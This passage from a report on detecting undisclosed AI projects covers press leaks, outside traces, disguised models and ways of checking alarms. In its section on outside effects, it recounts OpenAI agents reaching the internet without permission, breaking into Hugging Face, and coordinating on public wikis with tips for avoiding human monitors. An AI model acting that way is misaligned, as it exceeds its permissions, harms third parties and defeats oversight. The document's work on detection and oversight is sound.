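The exposed draft revealed the model without Anthropic's agreement, but it existed only because the company wanted to publish an announcement. A developer that planned to keep a model in-house would have had no such draft to leave exposed. The promotional draft was good evidence that the model existed but much weaker evidence of how capable it was, even with Anthropic's confirmation, because both the draft and the confirmation came from the company that would be selling the model.

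*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, relies on more than two dozen sources rather than on documents. The sources described debates inside and around Anthropic and OpenAI about models that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

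OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Mills quotes neither company denying that such models existed. A denial would have been difficult because an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

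The Axios article is stronger evidence than the draft announcement on one point, because its sources were not trying to sell anything. Some may have wanted to slow their employers down and so had a reason to stress the danger, but two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same debate. The article is less useful for tracing a particular project because it gives no model names, training dates or FLOP totals. Readers therefore can't work out how long after training it appeared.

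| Project | Start | Exposure in the press | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halford's hotel injections | 2013 or earlier | November 2017 | At least 4 years |
| Theranos's public testing | Late 2013 | October 2015 | About 2 years |
| St. Kitts trial | April 2016 | August 2017 | 16 months |
| Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | 30 days |
| Unreleased models described by Axios | Unknown | November 24, 2026 | Unknown |

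The short lag for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much faster a reporter can work with documents, though it is weak evidence about models that nobody plans to announce. Fortune published on the day it contacted Anthropic, whereas Carreyrou needed ten months to turn Clapper's doubts into a story. In ten months, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a reporter who got a vague tip on the first day of training might not publish until the model was finished.

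### Access, lawyers and technical judgment

Another reporter saw the problem at Theranos eleven months before Carreyrou's story but gave up on it. In KFF Health News' *The Tale Of Theranos And The Mysterious Fire Alarm*, the reporter recalls arranging an interview with Holmes in 2014. The company's publicist asked whether the story would have other sources and hinted that Holmes might be unavailable if it did. At a drugstore in Palo Alto, every patient the reporter spoke to had to give blood from a vein. The company's representatives then threatened to cancel the interview unless the reporter found someone getting a finger-prick. The reporter made a few more calls, got a lawyer's assurance that well over half of the tests used a finger-prick, and dropped the feature.

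Reporters who accepted Theranos's terms got Holmes on the record and largely repeated her story, according to RealClearHealth's *The Secret Culprit in the Theranos Mess* (2016). The AP's arrangement with He Jiankui raises a related problem, because a news organization that agrees to wait for an exclusive may know about a project weeks before the public does. An AI company could offer a reporter the same bargain, with access to its chief executive or early access to a model.

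Carreyrou refused to let his story depend on an interview, and Theranos turned to lawyers. One lawyer threatened to sue the widow of Ian Gibbons, a company scientist, after she talked to the Journal. The company asked several patients and doctors to sign statements that Carreyrou had misrepresented them, and two did. A man waited all day outside Cheung's new workplace to deliver a letter accusing her of stealing trade secrets. Carreyrou now advises reporters to involve their employer's lawyers early. A freelancer or small newspaper may not have lawyers, and a leading AI company can afford at least as many as Theranos could.

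Reporters can also lack the expertise to judge technical evidence. Roger Parloff's June 2014 Fortune cover story, which made Holmes famous, reported that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe. The company had shown him what looked like studies validating scores of tests, but Parloff admits that he "lacked the expertise to assess their significance." He did notice a contradiction when Holmes told him the company sometimes drew blood from veins to cope with volume. When he asked how that would help, the company said the answer would involve trade secrets, and he left the exchange out of his article.

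Reporters can ask outside experts to check what they can't judge themselves. Regalado had a gene-editing scientist check his registry documents before publishing, and Taylor asked specialists about Halford's methods. This works less well for an unreleased AI model. Pauwels could examine Anthropic's exposed files, but no outside expert could run the model to check the draft's claims about it. Most people who could judge such claims work for the developer, a competitor, or a group like METR that needs the developer's permission.

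Reporters also pay more attention to some companies than to others. All the unreleased models in these stories belonged to Anthropic or OpenAI, which many reporters cover full time. A local newspaper had reported on the St. Kitts trial months before it became a national story, and Thiel's name probably helped it spread. His fame also distorted the coverage. Some outlets reported that he had paid for the trial, but Thiel Capital formally invested on August 23, 2017, a year after it ended. An unknown company with 10,000 chips would not have a famous investor or a reporter assigned to it.

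### Which hidden projects a reporter could find

The press has so far been the best channel for detecting kind (a), an unannounced model at a known company. Reporters know where the employees work, hundreds of people may know about the model, and the company has a reputation to protect when a reporter asks for comment. Anthropic, for example, confirmed its model within a day. But such a story usually shows only that a model exists, and readers may still not learn when training began or how large it was.

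For kind (b), unreported training on rented chips, the story would be the missing notice. The European Commission does not publish these notices, so a reporter can't check for one the way Taylor checked the university's conduct against its promise. Someone at the company, the cloud provider or the Commission would have to reveal that no notice arrived. The reporter could then ask the Commission about it, and the question alone might prompt an official check.

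Reporters have done well at finding the supply side of kind (c), as with the Shanghai loan filing and the resellers who advertise restricted chips. The cluster itself is harder to find, because its few staff may incriminate themselves by talking and it has no customers who could complain, as the Phoenix patients did.

How much reporters can uncover about a state project, kind (d), depends largely on the country. In an open country, an insider can take documents to the press, as Edward Snowden did with the PRISM surveillance program. Under censorship, local reporters may be unable to publish, and a source risks prison. Foreign reporters can still work from public documents, such as He Jiankui's registry entry and the Shanghai loan filing, both from China. But the people who filed those documents wanted something in return, and a military laboratory with its own budget and chips has no such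 reason to file anything publicly.

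## Effects noticed by outsiders

A project whose operators file nothing and talk to no reporters may still change something that other people are measuring. In May 2018, atmospheric scientists announced that someone was probably making CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical that countries had agreed to stop producing by 2010. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing left traces on other organizations' computers. In both main cases, outsiders published their findings before OpenAI said anything.

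### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, ended its production, and countries reported making almost none after 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to shrink gradually.

Two scientific networks have measured CFC-11 at remote sites since the late 1970s. One belongs to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the other is an international group called AGAGE. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys roughly 2 percent of the gas each year, so scientists can work out emissions from a balance much like the one UNSCOM drew up for growth medium:

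emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then about half as fast. In a simple model, annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tons, or about a quarter. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that increase. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases.

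Readings from the remote sites could not locate the source of the CFC-11. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used readings from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Combining these with wind models, they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tons a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest remained unexplained, partly because large areas of the world have no station near enough to detect emissions.

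In the summer of 2018, reporters from *The New York Times* and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found the factories by contacting Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told the agency that they used CFC-11. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before 2013. The exposure probably helped, but it may not fully explain the fall. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals had started falling a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018.

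Detection took more than five years from the start of the rise, and finding the source took another year. But unlike most investigators, the scientists running the networks had measurements from before the cheating began, so they knew what the decline should have looked like, and nobody had to suspect a crime for the measurements to continue. The gas also spreads around the world and lasts for decades, so a station thousands of kilometers away eventually registers it. However, the networks can detect only large changes, and a single foam factory would have made no visible difference.

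### What Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed

Over the weekend of July 11, 2026, someone broke into part of the systems at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company uses an AI model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security records, and it detected the intruder because several warnings fitted together. Its staff then had AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, and they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models refused to help because the log was full of attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

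From all this, Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not whose it was. The company wrote in its disclosure that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was commercial or freely downloadable.

The agents were OpenAI's, and they had acted outside the limits the company intended for them. OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, according to the technical report it published in August.

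| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
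| July 5 | OpenAI's security monitoring | An outage, and then signs of a break-in to an internal service | Staff took the service offline and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | The intrusion into its own systems | It contained the attack and told the public |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual use of login credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

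The alert on July 19 came 54 days after the first of these observations and eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own network. When OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was responsible, it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate, but the later report describes no alert that identified the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

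The two companies found the connection by comparing what each had discovered. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It might eventually have traced that name to OpenAI without help. If the agents had belonged to a group with smuggled chips, kind (c), nobody would have contacted Hugging Face to compare credentials.

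The intrusion also revealed a model the public might never have heard of otherwise. On July 21, OpenAI mentioned an unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a week later it said this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the relevant training runs began during May and June. The public therefore learned of the model within about 12 weeks of the start of those runs, though earlier stages of training may have begun long before. The technical report mentioned a second internal model, related to the forthcoming Astra, that had broken into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

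Outsiders learned of one prototype, never meant for release, from the damage it did to Hugging Face. Such a prototype probably has no draft announcement that could leak, whereas Claude Mythos Preview had one.

### Fifteen thousand edits on a forgotten wiki

After the attack on Hugging Face, a few researchers wondered whether AI agents had left traces elsewhere on the internet. Two of them were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the team asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of website agents might be able to write on, then searched the kinds it named, which included old wikis.

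In late August the search led to DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but AI agents made more than 15,000 in May and June 2026. They used its pages to share answers to timed research tasks and tips for avoiding human monitors. Reuters reported the discovery on September 4.

Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, describe three clues that pointed to OpenAI:

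- About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26".
- Public server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- People at OpenAI had visited the site repeatedly.

The names alone prove little, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a form. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that 98.5 percent of the edits came from Azure addresses, but this is also weak evidence, since Microsoft rents Azure to a huge number of customers. The timing of visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco is much stronger evidence. Addresses on that network, browsing at a human pace, first appeared in the logs on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. A prankster could have faked the names, but it would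 be a remarkable coincidence if he had also stopped the day after OpenAI's staff visited. Another burst of edits came on July 1 and 2, so whatever OpenAI did in June may not have stopped every agent.

If the visitors understood what they were seeing, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki 75 days before the public did. Reuters' sources gave a later date, saying company officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer can shut down a test that goes wrong without telling an executive. Four people also told Reuters that legal advisers and others at OpenAI had resisted a wider investigation.

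OpenAI first replied that it could not comment on a report it had not seen, and that claims that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation were false. It confirmed the episode the day after publication. It said it had not disclosed the "wiki incident" because it had treated such behavior as a research matter for its technical publications, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* considers the distinction real, since only the attack had security consequences for a third party. But the distinction left OpenAI to decide which episodes outsiders would hear about. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an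 incident report but would not give the date.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on September 16 and included the six incidents mentioned earlier. The company had promised the framework on September 5, so the outsiders' discovery led to disclosure beyond the wiki.

### From one wiki to dozens of sites

Once the researchers had published their data, others could search for the same habits elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases. He was sharing new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers, which soon had a list of at least 14 sites.

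By September 9, Reuters had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups, who had matched identical strings of text, similar usernames and questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that one researcher counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone they spoke to put the number above ten, but Reuters could not confirm each claim. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that one site was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008, where agents made close to 30 edits.

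The website urlquery.net checks web addresses for security threats and keeps a public log of the checks. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report finding agents in that log from March 6, more than two months before the first edits on DseWiki. Many were after the same data as the agents on the wiki, and their activity collapsed on the same day. There are fainter signs from November 2025, but the researchers are less sure that those came from the same agents.

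| Effect | Began | Became public | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CFC-11 emissions | About 2012 | May 2018 | More than 5 years |
| Agent activity in urlquery.net's log | March 6, 2026 | September 23, 2026 | 201 days |
| Edits on DseWiki | May 24, 2026 | September 4, 2026 | 103 days |
| Commands run on Hugging Face's servers | July 11, 2026 | July 16 (intrusion), July 21 (source) | 5 and 10 days |

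Hugging Face noticed quickly because it pays people to guard its own property. Anyone could have seen the wiki's traces for more than three months, and the log's for more than six, but nobody was looking. Such lags can also be measured only for effects that someone eventually found. Von Arx said of the remaining traces, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### Models under false names

Some developers deliberately show the public an unreleased model but hide its name. On LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Companies use it to test models before release, often under invented names.

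In late April 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. Visitors tried to identify it by asking it who had made it, which is unreliable because models trained on text from other models sometimes name the wrong company. A better clue was that it failed on the same unusual strings of characters as OpenAI's models. This suggested that it used OpenAI's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces before the model processes it. Observers also compare a mystery model's writing style, its formatting and the date of the latest events it can describe.

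Many people correctly guessed from the clues that the model came from OpenAI, but some thought it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. On May 13, about two weeks after these guesses, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and one of its researchers confirmed that a version had been on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

Such tests can involve many models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A watcher who tracks unfamiliar names can learn that a company has something new, but it may be a minor variant that never appears again. The developer also chooses what to submit. It will submit models it hopes to sell, and it has no reason to submit one it wants to keep secret.

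### A model that never touches the outside

None of these discoveries would have been possible if the models had stayed on closed networks. A state laboratory, kind (d), could train a model on computers with no internet connection and use it to design weapons or analyze intercepted messages without leaving a record on any website. If the state used the model to attack foreign computers, the victims might notice, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that they would struggle to tell which model was responsible, let alone where it was trained or how many FLOP its training used.

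When a company has an unannounced model, kind (a), or fails to report a run on rented chips, kind (b), the chance of an outside effect depends on how much access the model has. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by isolating its research models more strictly and restricting their internet access. That makes another attack less likely, but outsiders will also see fewer traces of models in development. A year in which outsiders notice no effects would therefore be weak evidence that companies have no powerful unreleased models.

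The evidence also comes late in a project. A model has to be good enough to do something noticeable, so most of its training is usually over by then. OpenAI's agents were a partial exception because some left traces during training runs. Even so, they had been active for months before anyone outside the company recognized them.

### What a standing search would need

The CFC-11 networks detected a violation that nobody had reported because they had measured the same thing in the same places for decades. A comparable search for AI agents would need places where the normal level of activity is low and known, such as DseWiki. That site usually received 20 edits in ten years, so a week with 13,000 edits was more than 300,000 times busier than normal, and a simple automatic count would have raised an alarm. The same number of edits would be much harder to detect on Wikipedia. Searchers could watch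 a few thousand neglected wikis and text-sharing sites, and add decoy pages that no human has a reason to visit.

The records also have to survive. DseWiki's moderator deleted many of the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history. The security firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining public data about agents that had targeted Australian government websites. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) concluded that some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so they could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. The log at urlquery.net is also incomplete because it omits private checks. Website owners would have to keep their logs for at least six or seven months to cover a lag as long as the one from March to September.

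Tracing a site to a company would be harder than finding it. Most of the sites that volunteers found in September were still untraced when Axios reported on them. Microsoft could look up which customer was using an Azure address at a given time, but a volunteer can't make it do so. A standing search would need an agreement with the large cloud companies, or an official with the power to ask them. That would help with projects of kind (b), which run on rented machines. For a private cluster, the searchers would have to ask an internet provider instead, possibly in a country that refuses to cooperate.

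False alarms would be common. Many people now run AI agents for ordinary purposes, and a badly configured shopping assistant can also fill a web page with nonsense. If developers published the addresses their agents use, or had the agents identify themselves, searchers could exclude most of this traffic. The matching that worked in September also depended on phrases and names from one group of agents, and another company's agents might share none of them. Looking for unusual volume is cruder, but it doesn't depend on new models behaving like earlier ones.

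Finally, the people who see the traces first need somewhere to report them. A moderator noticed the strange edits on DseWiki on June 2, nine days after they began, and cleaned them up as spam. If an office had been collecting and comparing such reports, it could have started asking questions 94 days before Reuters published the story.

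## Checking whether an alarm is true

If an office collected reports of strange AI activity, someone would have to sort the true ones from the mistaken ones. Three disputes over weapons show how hard this can be. The first alarm was true, the second was probably false but still has defenders, and the third was false and helped to justify a war.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. US agencies believed a military laboratory there had accidentally released spores, which would have suggested a banned weapons program. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

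The Soviet explanation was plausible. The region's livestock had carried anthrax since before 1917, animals south of the city died of it that spring, and the authorities had burned uninspected meat at highway checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and three colleagues found their case plausible but wanted more evidence (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

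Autopsies were the first test, because swallowed and inhaled spores damage different organs. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 victims, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the dead had inhaled the spores.

Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 to find the source. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, a government list of the dead and interviews with relatives to work out where each victim had spent the first days of April. Of 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had been in a strip about 4 km long running south from the military laboratory. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve classes, which started on Monday, April 2, at an army base inside the strip.

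Airport records showed that the wind blew along this strip for most of that Monday, but in fewer than 2 percent of the readings for the rest of April. Six villages where animals had died lay on the same line, up to 50 km away. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to cause deaths along the path of the wind.

One objection was that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels. In their model, the dose at the center of the cloud fell 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 km, but the total dose across its width fell only fourfold. Many people farther away would therefore still have inhaled spores.

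The team published its map more than 15 years after the leak. It spent most of that time waiting for permission to visit. The map also doesn't show what went wrong inside the laboratory. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of a Soviet biological weapons organization, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, but Western inspectors had not been allowed in to check.

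### Yellow rain

On September 13, 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced "physical evidence" that someone was using toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. The US government blamed Soviet-backed forces. Refugees who belonged to the Hmong, a highland people of Laos who had fought on the American side, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain. Some handed in leaves with yellow spots.

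According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), Haig's physical evidence was one laboratory's unconfirmed analysis of a single leaf and stem sample from Cambodia. Army intelligence staff had thought it "ill-advised" to publicize the result before anyone had repeated the test.

American investigators had held samples of the yellow spots since 1979. In January 1982 a British government scientist put some of the material under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. US officials then suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to help the toxins stay in the body. Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, offered the simpler explanation that the spots were bee droppings.

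*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes the tests that separated the two explanations. The pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and the mixture differed even between spots on the same leaf, which one would not expect from a Soviet factory. In a sample that had reportedly contained toxins, the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984, two and a half years after Haig's speech, Meselson, Seeley and a Thai colleague watched wild bees, flying too high to be seen easily, drop hundreds of thousands of such spots over an acre or more.

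A US government team also reinterviewed witnesses. One man who had said he saw attacks on a village now said that others had told him about them. Army interviewers in 1979 had spoken only to refugees who claimed to be direct witnesses or victims, so they never heard from anyone who might have disagreed.

Other laboratories' tests did not support the toxin results either. A University of Minnesota laboratory had found 143 parts per million of one toxin in a yellow sample, but American and British military laboratories found none in their portions of it. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no such toxins in any. Army intelligence argued that the toxins had decayed, but Meselson and Robinson reply that the toxins are stable when pure and that no experiment has shown such decay in stored samples.

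Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reached the opposite conclusion in 2007 after reviewing 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They think someone probably used chemical or toxin weapons, though they can't say which ones or who used them. They point out that bees don't explain the reports of other colors, the toxins reported in victims' blood and urine, or the 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where nobody has observed such bee flights.

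Katz and Singer sorted the evidence into 12 blocks and scored most of them for reliability and for how well they fit each explanation. Deliberate attacks averaged 7.64 out of 10 and natural causes 5.42. But several blocks that favored attacks rely heavily on refugees' testimony, so the method counts some evidence more than once.

The two sides disagree about the laboratory records. Katz and Singer write that 26 of the 146 alleged victims tested were positive and that every comparison sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 Army intelligence report that lists 146 people as the comparison group, 24 of them positive. If the second account is right, a positive result is almost no evidence of whether someone was attacked. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the samples have been destroyed.

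The evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings is very strong, even though Meselson was defending his own theory. Some of the other reports may still have described real chemical attacks. The US government never withdrew its charge.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminum alloy. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. On April 10 the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program," according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

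The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day and suggested conventional weapons. By May 9 it had found that Iraq had previously bought similar tubes for rockets. The CIA said that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge by the engineer Gernot Zippe, but the measurements fit the rockets much better:

| | Tubes Iraq wanted | Iraq's known rocket tubes | Closest Zippe rotor |
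|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |

The CIA's other arguments didn't help decide between the two explanations. Iraq had tried to hide the purchase, but sanctions banned it from importing any military goods, so it would have hidden a rocket order too. The agencies also claimed that Iraq was paying a premium. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports that the Department of Energy had asked an American manufacturer for a quote on the same tubes, and the quote was higher than Iraq's price.

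The lack of related purchases was more revealing. A real centrifuge program would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialized parts, and there was no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*.

The CIA's view nevertheless prevailed in the national intelligence estimate of October 2002. About ten agencies had one vote each, and only the Department of Energy and the State Department dissented, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). The majority was weaker evidence for the CIA's view than it seemed. The CIA had issued at least nine more reports on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002 without adding new evidence. It also gave outside contractors only the analysis that supported its conclusion, and they finished their work in a day. When Senate staff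 asked why the CIA had excluded the Department of Energy from its tests of the tubes, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visited the Iraqi factory. They found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes, and many unused tubes that had corroded outdoors. The corrosion explained why Iraq wanted the new tubes to have a protective coating, a feature the CIA had linked to centrifuges. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that there was no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The United States invaded Iraq the same month, almost two years after the Department of Energy had correctly suggested that the tubes were for rockets.

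### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

A similar dispute about AI began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for models that rivaled American ones at a much lower stated cost. DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper that training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. DeepSeek noted in the paper that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

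Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which the United States had barred from sale to China since 2022. He offered no documents. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but as a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, and Nvidia had been allowed to sell the last two to China for a time. The two estimates may not be independent, because the founder of SemiAnalysis had posted a similar number in November 2024 and Wang may have been repeating it.

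Much of the argument confused the chips used for one training run with all the chips the company had. The first figure can be checked roughly. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter (a number inside the model that it uses for a given piece of text) per token, or piece of text:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this main phase of training. At that figure, each chip would have performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 35 percent of the speed that Parshall uses for the H100. That is a normal rate, so the claim is believable. Anyone can check the model's size because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count is the company's own figure.

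DeepSeek's total number of chips is much less certain. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official gave no public evidence, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer. That September, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned some A100s, an older chip. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't show DeepSeek's total because they count Chinese companies as a group.

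The small training run is therefore plausible, and DeepSeek probably had many more chips than it used for that run. None of these statements establishes that it had 50,000, or how many were smuggled. Serial numbers or delivery records could show how many were smuggled, as they did for the rack in Shanghai.

### Four steps for checking an alarm

An investigator should check an alarm against evidence from a different source, such as a thermal image of a building to check an import record. Several reports can repeat one person's guess, as the CIA's nine reports on Iraq's aluminum tubes did, and two news stories based on the same official are not independent evidence. The investigator should therefore trace each claim back to whoever first measured or saw something.

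**2. Writing down the best innocent explanation.** It helps if the person doing this has the relevant expertise and doesn't believe the alarm. The Department of Energy found the rocket explanation within a month because its analysts looked for other uses of the tubes.

**3. Investigators should decide what observation would rule that explanation out before they collect more evidence.** Otherwise they can easily treat every new fact as confirmation, as the CIA did with Iraq's secrecy about the tubes.

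| Alarm | Innocent explanation | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| A building draws 10 MW around the clock | It is a cryptocurrency mine | Delivery records for thousands of AI chips |
| An importer bought more chips than inspectors found | The rest are in storage or in transit | A later count that includes warehouses and tests random machines |
| A cloud customer used enough computing to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | It was running a chatbot | Records of one long training job on thousands of connected chips |
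| AI agents with a company's name edit a website | Someone is impersonating the company | The cloud provider's record of who rented the machines |

Ruling out one innocent explanation doesn't prove guilt. The chips in the first row might belong to a company that has nothing to hide.

**4. The investigator should ask the party to respond.** They should save copies of the evidence first, because it could be taken, as the hospital records were when the KGB seized them. They should ask for something that others can check, such as a delivery record or the start date of a training run. A detailed answer is useful even if it is false, because it can be tested. For example, autopsies could test the Soviet doctors' claim that most victims had intestinal anthrax.

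These steps take time, and a cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the EU threshold in about a month. Officials may therefore have to preserve records or pause a shipment before they know whether the alarm is true.

### Who can act on a confirmed alarm

The European Commission has the broadest powers over AI models. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, restrict the model's sale in Europe and impose fines. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. An investigation could clarify whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. The Commission has much less leverage over a developer with no business in Europe.

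California's attorney general can issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit, and can use the lawsuit to obtain documents and question witnesses under oath. These powers could reveal a great deal about an unannounced model (a) or an unreported training run (b), if California's courts have jurisdiction over the company. The office has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and is seeking a court order and penalties.

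For smuggled chips, kind (c), the main tool is US export control. Officials can refuse licenses, stop shipments, prosecute sellers and check on buyers abroad. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a State Department program for arms exports that checks buyers before it grants a license and after delivery. Visiting inspectors can establish whether the goods are where they should be, but not what a chip has computed, and visits are difficult without the host government's cooperation.

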